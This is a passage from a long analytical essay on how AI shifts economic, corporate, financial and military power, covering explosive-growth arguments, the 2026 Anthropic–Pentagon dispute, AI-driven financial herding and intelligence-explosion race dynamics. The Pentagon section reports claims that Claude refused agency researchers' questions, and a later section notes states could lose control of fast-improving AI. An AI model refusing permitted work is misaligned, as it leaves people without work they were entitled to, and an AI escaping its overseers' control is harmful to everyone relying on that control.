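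Other countries have strong positions in parts of the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a war over Taiwan could halt both the American and Chinese build-outs. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to specialise in chips, energy or talent, or to benefit from using AI well. If Ding is right, using AI well is a sensible plan. Segal doubts they could ever catch up if frontier models keep needing vast capital and begin to improve themselves.

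### The argument for explosive growth

None of these differences would matter much for military power if AI added a few tenths of a percent to growth. Some economists and AI researchers expect far more. They use the term "explosive growth" for output that rises by something like 30 percent a year. At that rate a country would be about ten times as rich after a decade as an initially equal rival growing at 3 percent. The argument has four premises:

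1. A shortage of human labour, including the labour of researchers, is what mainly holds back output.
2. AI, together with robots, will be able to do nearly all the work that people do.
3. Firms can build AI workers in months from chips, machines and electricity, whereas a person takes about two decades to grow up and train.
4. Owners will reinvest much of what the AI workers produce in more AI workers, and nothing else essential will run short.

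In a standard model of the economy, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is machines and buildings and L is labour. If L stays fixed, doubling K raises output by only 26 percent, because there are not enough people to work the new machines, so investment alone cannot keep growth high. But if machines can do the work of people, doubling the machines also doubles the labour, and output doubles. The growth rate is then the return on investment times the share of that return that owners reinvest. If a dollar of chips and robots earns 50 cents a year after wear and tear, and owners reinvest half of that, the economy grows by 25 percent a year. New ideas from AI researchers would raise the return, and growth would accelerate.

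History gives little support for a jump to explosive growth. According to the blog survival8 (2026), American living standards have risen by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, even as electricity, antibiotics, jet aircraft and the internet arrived. Believers in explosive growth can fairly reply that none of those inventions could replace human inventors, but their argument then depends heavily on AI doing nearly all work, including physical work, and not just most office work.

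*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, examines how slow-growing sectors can limit the growth of the whole economy. When one kind of product becomes very cheap, people spend most of their money on whatever is still expensive, so overall growth comes to depend on the sectors that improve slowly. For example, if people must still do a tenth of the work in developing a drug, such as watching patients for side effects, development would be at most ten times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. Nordhaus also checked economic data for signs that growth was about to accelerate, such as a rapid rise in the share of income going to owners of capital, and most of his tests were negative.

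Those data predate the wide use of large language models. Even if a bottleneck limits how productive an economy can become, growth could still be fast before it reaches that limit. An economy that became ten times as productive over 20 years would grow by about 12 percent a year, which is enough to transform the balance of power.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, reached a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). For small changes, the gain in productivity roughly equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over times the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu used studies suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 percent, productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over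 the whole decade.

The formula is more convincing than the numbers. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and agents can now do hours of work that the studies behind the 20 percent did not cover. If AI took over 40 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent of their cost, the gain would be 12 percent over a decade, or a little over 1 percent a year. That would be very good for a rich country, but far from explosive growth. The formula leaves out new products and AI's effect on research, where believers in explosive growth expect most of the gain.

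### What AI has added to American output so far

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building and equipping data centres had made American gross domestic product (GDP) about 0.3 percent higher by the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the boom. The increase is about 0.6 percent if it includes extra spending by shareholders who became richer as the stock market rose. Both figures are total increases over about two years, not additions to annual growth, and a fall in share prices could undo much of the gain.

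The effect is small because American firms buy most of the equipment abroad. Spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which do not count as American output. The estimate also covers only the effect of spending on AI, not any benefit from using it. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

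Furman's figure of 0.6 percent is worth about 200 billion dollars a year. The United States spends roughly 3 percent of its national income on defence, so the boom would add about 6 billion dollars to the military budget at that rate, less than half the price of an aircraft carrier. So far AI has added far more to American power through what the armed forces can buy from AI companies than through economic growth.

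### Companies as powers in their own right

Owning the computers that run AI gives companies a kind of power. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the computing power attributed to the United States, about three quarters of the world's total, belongs to a handful of firms and not to the government. According to Segal, Washington put 3.3 billion dollars into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private American investment in AI was more than 109 billion in 2024.

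Segal argues that these firms could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state's access to models and computing power in a dispute over tax. They also understand their systems better than regulators do. But companies have no armies or courts, and their data centres need permits and power from the states where they are located. A small country that depends on an American model may have little choice about the terms, while the American government can choose among several suppliers and change the law.

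### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much power a company has against its own government. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), and the armed forces began using Claude on classified systems. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

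On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred the company from military contracts and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran at the time, so the government was excluding a supplier it could not immediately replace.

The Pentagon's main reason was reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. It argued that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, that Congress had written the laws for use against hostile suppliers, and that the Pentagon had not given it proper notice or a chance to respond. The company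 estimated its lost business at billions of dollars, which no court has confirmed.

Anthropic won the first ruling on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not tell contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic.

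On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings differ mainly because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had prompted the order. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Four days after the ruling, Trump and Anthropic's leadership signed the White House safety accord.

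The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable, since commanders don't want to learn of a software company's objections during a battle. But that worry is a better reason to buy a different model than to stop other contractors from using Claude, unless their products would fail in the same way. The majority's reading would also cover almost any supplier that updates its software, since such a supplier could in theory manipulate it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, and that the court relied instead on the company's role in training and updating the model.

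On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

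Exclusion has not ruined Anthropic. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised 81.3 billion dollars, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing and more than 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract. A firm with that much money from other sources can afford to refuse the military. But the Pentagon turned to another supplier for the same uses, so restrictions on military AI that depend on one company's terms last only as long as its competitors insist on them too.

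## Financial power and financial stability

AI could shift financial power from one country to another, and it could make the whole financial system more likely to break down. People often conflate these two effects. A country whose stock market attracts savings from around the world during an AI boom gains power, but it also has the most to lose if the boom ends badly.

### Where profits and capital gather

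The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, accounts for about half the value of all listed shares in the world, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). AI companies made up about half of the index in June, up from a quarter in 2022. These companies therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the value of the world's listed shares.

High share prices let a company raise a lot of money while giving up little ownership. Alphabet, which owns Google, raised just under 85 billion dollars this way in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that money comes from foreign savers, who in effect help to pay for American data centres. But a pension fund in Oslo or Tokyo that buys the index also shares in any profits or losses. The United States has come to depend on very few firms. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble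 period, IMF warns* (2025) reports the International Monetary Fund's concern about this.

States also use finance as a weapon by cutting opponents off from money and payments. In 2022, the United States and its allies froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves and removed several large Russian banks from SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment instructions between banks. Such sanctions work because the dollar is hard to avoid. A survey by the Bank for International Settlements found that the dollar was on one side of about 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025.

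There is little evidence that AI has changed this power. AI could help officials spot shell companies in payment records and help smugglers forge invoices, but there is no public data on which effect is larger. The boom has not reliably strengthened the dollar either. The IMF noted in October 2025 that the dollar had fallen by 10 percent, and the Bank of England's scenario for a crash in AI shares includes a further, lasting fall in the currency. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier describes what finance produces as a web of credible promises. If that is right, the reach of American sanctions depends more on foreign trust in American institutions than on who has the best AI model.

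### How a small loss spreads

Banks and funds are fragile mainly because they invest borrowed money. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, which leaves its owners with equity of 5. If the assets fall by 3 percent, to 97, the bank still owes 95, so its equity drops from 5 to 2, a loss of 60 percent. Its assets are now more than 48 times its equity, up from 20 times. To get back to 20 times, the bank would have to sell 57 of its assets and use the money to repay debt, leaving it with assets of 40.

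Sales on that scale push prices down. A second bank of the same size might own none of the assets that fell first but keep half its money in the bonds that the first bank is selling. If the bonds lose 4 percent, the second bank loses 2 percent of its assets, or 40 percent of its equity, and has a reason to sell too. Its sales may then lower the value of the first bank's remaining assets, and a 5 percent drop in those would wipe out the first bank's remaining equity.

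Regulators can let real banks run down their safety buffers for a while, and a central bank can lend to them against their bonds so that they don't have to sell. Hedge funds usually have less time, because their lenders can demand more collateral immediately. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds' balances with the brokers who finance their share trading rose by around 40 percent in a year, to a record. It also reports that the funds had crowded into sectors such as semiconductors.

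### Similar models, similar decisions

AI could make more firms sell at the same moment. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) treats a crisis as a game in which each institution hit by a shock can run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay, by holding on and perhaps buying. Staying is the right choice if most others stay, because prices then recover. But if most others run, the first to leave get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt.

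When Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, but Credit Suisse lost 5.5 billion dollars and Nomura 2.87 billion, according to Jon Danielsson's lecture slides for *Global Financial Systems* (2026). AI systems that learn from the same data and pursue the same objective will tend to make the same choice. They don't need to communicate, because one system's sales move the price and the others react to it. This similarity could also calm a market if they all chose not to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, rather than creating crises from nothing.

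In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to pull their money out of a simulated fund. One group used Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which action brings the best results. These investors all withdrew even when the fund's underlying investments were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after one bad result and so never finds out that it is usually safe. Investors run by large language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but when conditions were middling they failed to coordinate and their withdrawals were hard to predict.

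A simulated fund differs greatly from real trading, but the result weakens the claim that banks relying on the same few language models will inevitably rush into the same trades. It also suggests that regulators need to know which kind of AI a firm uses, as well as its supplier. How much this matters today is uncertain. A presentation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national regulators, described AI adoption in finance as "not yet transformational". By March 2026 the Bank of England expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

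### The flash crash and the speed of crises

Markets have already had a crisis in which automated trading sped up the selling. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell S&P 500 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to account for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent at its lowest point, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

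No bank failed, because the crash was over before anyone had to settle trades at the low prices. American regulators later introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. It is reassuring that a five-second pause was enough to stop the crash, but a pause helps only if people use it to discover that nothing is wrong. More time to think would not have solved the problem in 2008, because the mortgages were bad.

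Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Central bank rescues are much slower, because officials have to meet, agree and find out who needs money. If rescue is likely to come too late, an AI system has a stronger reason to pull money out early, so slow rescues make a crisis more likely as well as harder to stop. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore favour lending facilities that start automatically when stress reaches a set level.

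A published trigger for cheap loans would be a known, fixed rule, which Danielsson's own slides warn is a good target for AI to optimise against. Brunnermeier instead proposes keeping some markets separate, with a human fallback. That would be slower and more expensive in normal times, but people would still have somewhere to trade if they no longer understood what the AI systems were doing.

### Shared suppliers and attacks on banks

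Even firms that make different decisions can fail together if they buy from the same supplier. The FSB's October 2025 work on monitoring AI adoption looks at how critical the supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a customer could switch. A model that screens card payments for five large banks, with no replacement ready for months, would be a danger on all three criteria, while one that drafts a bank's marketing emails would matter little on any of them.

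Britain has a law that lets regulators oversee critical suppliers directly, but the Treasury had not used it by April 2026. A minister said the first decisions would come that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Supervisors may also come to rely on the same models as banks. Danielsson points out that they would then miss the same problems, and might take agreement between the banks' reports and their own analysis as evidence that all was well. The flaw in this arrangement is fairly clear, but the risk is latent and nobody can yet name what would trigger it.

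Cyber attacks add to the danger because AI now finds software flaws quickly. Banks have to install many more patches, and a rushed patch can cause an outage. In the Bank of England's middle scenario, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a small shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown at that supplier, disrupts several of those banks at once. In the worst scenario, unpatched flaws pile up and disruption spreads through payments and trading.

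Firms contain most attacks, as Danielsson notes, but he worries about what he calls a double coincidence, an attack that arrives when the system is already under stress. Banks would normally take a missing payment for a computer problem. On 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, they would have taken it for a sign of another bankruptcy and held on to their cash. An attack on the payment system could also stop a central bank's emergency loans from reaching the banks that need them.

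A state could wait for such a day, or help to bring it about by spreading false reports that a bank is failing. This may be the main way AI shifts financial power. A state needs a currency that everyone uses to impose effective sanctions, but not to carry out sabotage, so a state with no financial power could threaten a financially powerful one. No state has yet combined an AI-driven attack with a banking crisis. An attacker that trades heavily with its victim would also suffer from the damage.

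### The debt behind the data centres

The five "hyperscalers", Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits but now borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than 305 billion dollars of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and estimates their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over 4 trillion dollars, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

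An off-balance-sheet commitment typically arises when a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees the debt. The loan doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's debts, but the hyperscaler may still have to pay. Some of the revenue is also circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything.

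Much of the debt runs for more than ten years. Most of it has paid for buildings rather than chips, and a building that cannot house the latest chips may lose its value long before the bonds fall due. Shortages have so far kept old chips in use, which helps lenders.

Who holds the debt matters more than how large it is. The Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value from 2000 to 2002, but the United States had only a mild recession because most of the losses fell on shareholders. The mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 hit banks that had borrowed heavily, and the crisis spread worldwide. Danielsson thinks the AI boom threatens the financial system mainly if banks hold a lot of debt that supervisors cannot see clearly. Pension funds and insurers can absorb losses more slowly. In practice, banks are hard to separate from other investors because they also lend to the private funds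 that finance data centres.

### Do existing safeguards suffice?

The case that they do is fairly strong. The Bank of England examined a scenario in which American shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs jump. British output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower, well under half the fall of 2008 and 2009, and the banks had already passed stress tests that were harsher overall. A small real test came in November, when companies on the Nasdaq lost more than 4 trillion dollars of market value in a week. Prices partly rebounded, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November found that spillovers had been limited. The FSB considers that existing rules address many of the weaknesses AI could make worse, and it has since finalised 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Danielsson also says in *AI and Financial Stability*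 (2025) that AI generally makes finance cheaper and more robust.

The scenario assumed, however, that the markets for American and British government bonds would keep working, and the Bank of England said the consequences could have been worse if they had not. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to trade these bonds, and indebted governments have less money for a rescue than in 2008. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that a disorderly correction could spread across borders (2026). The two bodies' warnings are therefore not fully independent. The concern about several failures at once is still reasonable, and testing one shock at a time cannot address it. The FSB's decisions are also not binding.

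Existing safeguards would probably cope with a crash in AI shares alone, but nobody has shown that they would cope if a freeze in government bond trading and an attack on payment systems happened in the same week as the crash.

### Could a financial failure be catastrophic?

A stock market crash destroys no farms or power stations, so it could kill many millions only indirectly, for example through a long breakdown of payments that stopped food and fuel from reaching cities.

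Even then, people can improvise. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, the Irish carried on by accepting one another's cheques, which no bank could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans knew whose cheques were good. This would be much harder in a modern city where people pay by phone and don't know one another, though the government could ration goods, issue cash and order suppliers to extend credit. A financial failure could kill millions by itself, but this is unlikely.

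The political effect of a financial crisis is a more serious danger. The Nazi party won under 3 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression and a banking collapse had put millions out of work. Most historians think the slump helped Hitler gain power, though it was far from the only cause. A crisis that AI had made faster or deeper could do similar damage over years. If payments failed during a military confrontation, the crisis could also do harm within days, because a government might blame its rival and retaliate before it knew whether the cause was an attack, a faulty update or a wave of selling by trading programs.

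## Decisive advantage and the race to reach it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Better drones or a richer economy give a country a smaller lead, and rivals may later overtake it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the prospect of a decisive advantage is what makes AI development a race. No country can win a race for gross domestic product, because growth has no end point and a country that falls behind can catch up.

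The argument that AI could give one state this kind of lead has five premises:

1. AI can do much of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up, because each model helps to build a better one.
3. The leader's gap over its rivals widens.
4. The leader can turn that gap into military dominance.
5. Rivals cannot catch up or strike back in time.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the core of the argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Today's version of the argument starts before machines surpass people, with models that help human researchers, so it is possible to measure whether the process has begun.

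### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. In an assessment released on 5 November 2026, they estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

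The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details risked showing others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust METR. In METR's favour, it had criticised Anthropic before, objecting in a May review to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the company used in a risk report (METR, 2026).

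METR was equally sceptical of informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding has a limited effect if other parts of research are a bottleneck. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, all of the work together would go only 1.85 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and it may be a coincidence that his figure is close to 1.9.

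OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working alone, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23 percent. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff probably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so the rate for all research tasks could be lower.

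A success rate of 46 percent is still far too low for agents to run a project. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected mistakes, it would succeed about 2 percent of the time. People therefore still direct the work, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The first two premises are therefore partly true already. AI does a substantial share of the work at two leading companies, and at one of them progress has roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based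 this on its expectations for future models.

### Can the acceleration run away?

A single doubling of speed would not produce a decisive advantage. For that, the acceleration would probably have to continue, and whether it can do so depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard model of this. Let A be the efficiency of AI, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. If the amount of computing power is fixed, then

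dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant and λ measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers. It equals 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the research, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 percent less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer, so growth slows and the explosion ends. Nobody knows the true values for AI research.

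When λ exceeds β in the equation, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Neither Ord nor most people who use such models expect that to happen. One reason is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that however large each improvement is, A cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

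An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. If computers double in speed every two years and AI then takes over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling must take at least three months, because factories cannot produce new chips any faster, the first four doublings take three years and nine months. Speed then doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. It no longer becomes infinite, but a rival six months behind would have computers only a quarter as fast as the leader's. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion without making the race much safer.

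The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would get anywhere near this pace. Rendall and colleagues count his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites economic research which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance, for example at chess. A system that improved its own hardware or code a thousandfold might therefore become only somewhat more capable.

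Physical bottlenecks add to the doubt. Chip factories take years to build, and AI systems doing research need computers to run on as well as for their experiments, so they could have far more ideas than they can test. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

METR's evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that AI contributes little to its own development. It does not refute Thorstad, because research can speed up for a year or two and then slow down as the easier ideas run out. But even a temporary speedup might give the leader a decisive advantage if it came when the leader was close to a militarily crucial capability. Thorstad's argument therefore makes such an advantage less likely but does not rule it out.

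### From a lead to domination

When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a country further behind. If progress doubles in speed everywhere, the gap for a country that stays six months behind grows from half a year to a full year of progress at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows further, reaching a year and a half within twelve months.

But followers can catch up by training their models on the leader's answers or by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level would stop a determined attack by a major state. AI companies are at about level two or three and are very unlikely to reach four or five in a few months. Espionage has closed such a gap before, when spies in the American programme helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States.

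Theft would not erase the leader's whole advantage, because a stolen model still needs computers to run on. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, and the United States has far more computing power than China. If the advantage comes from running many AI researchers and planners at once, the United States could lose its secrets and keep much of its lead. But if one copy of the right program is enough, for example to find a flaw in an enemy's communications, theft would bring the two sides level.

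The fourth premise, that the leader could turn better AI into military dominance, is the weakest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI. A leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength would still depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. Software can design a new missile in an afternoon, but someone still has to test it, build a factory and produce it in large numbers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but even they expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Those fields include most weapons development. Cyber weapons are an exception, which is one reason they could change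 the military balance sooner.

A monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world has not been enough to dominate rival states. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another world war. A state with superintelligence might face fewer practical limits, but its rivals would have nuclear weapons, and it would need a way to neutralise those weapons to dominate them.

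A state that gains a decisive advantage from AI must also control that AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this harder, because people would have less time to test each model before the next one arrived. A state that pulls ahead of others faster is therefore more likely to lose control of its own systems.

### The fear of being overtaken

Fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage can cause a war, even if no such advantage is achievable. This fear grows out of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. AI makes the dilemma worse because the same data centre can train a medical assistant and a program for planning attacks. An outsider who sees only the building and its power lines has to guess what is being trained there, and a cautious general will assume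 it is meant for attack.

States that expect to fall behind have sometimes chosen to fight while they still could. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's rearmament would make it too strong for Germany within about three years, and many historians think this made them more willing to go to war. A promise from the stronger side may not help. If China or the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage, it could sincerely promise not to abuse it, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

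Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. An attack that risks national destruction is hard to justify as a precaution against a danger that may never arrive. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could persuade a government that it had only weeks to act. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because of the island's chip factories.

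Speed would also give leaders less time to find a way out of a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the 13-day Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

### Two payoff tables

Whether two rivals should race depends on how they rank four outcomes. Take two states, A and B, that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives A's payoff first. If racing looks safe and winning looks very valuable, the payoffs may be:

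| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state certain that its rival will hold back still does better by breaking its own promise and getting 4 instead of 3.

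If both states think that a race is dangerous even for the winner, the payoffs may be:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by holding back if B does too, and by racing if B races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better if p is greater than one half. Both sides can therefore prefer mutual restraint and still race, because each thinks the other will probably race.

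Beliefs about safety can turn one game into the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 to a state and joint restraint is worth 3. If a state believes that joint restraint is safe but that racing alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which counts as −16 for both states, the expected value of racing alone falls to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. That is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so the state is no longer tempted to cheat. The same is true whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent.

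If a state's rival is already racing, the state's choice depends on how much a second racer would add to the danger. Holding back doesn't protect it from a catastrophe its rival causes, so at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the value of holding back alone falls from 1 to −0.7. If joining the race raises that chance to 12 percent, joint racing is worth about −0.2, so the state should still join. If joining raises it to 20 percent, joint racing is worth −1.6, and the state should hold back whatever its rival does.

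The numbers are invented, but officials who disagree about racing often disagree about these quantities. An official who thinks safety research will keep the danger below 5 percent will see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who expects 10 percent will see a stag hunt. Views of the rival matter too. Some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and a leader who thinks that way about Chinese or American domination will accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid it.

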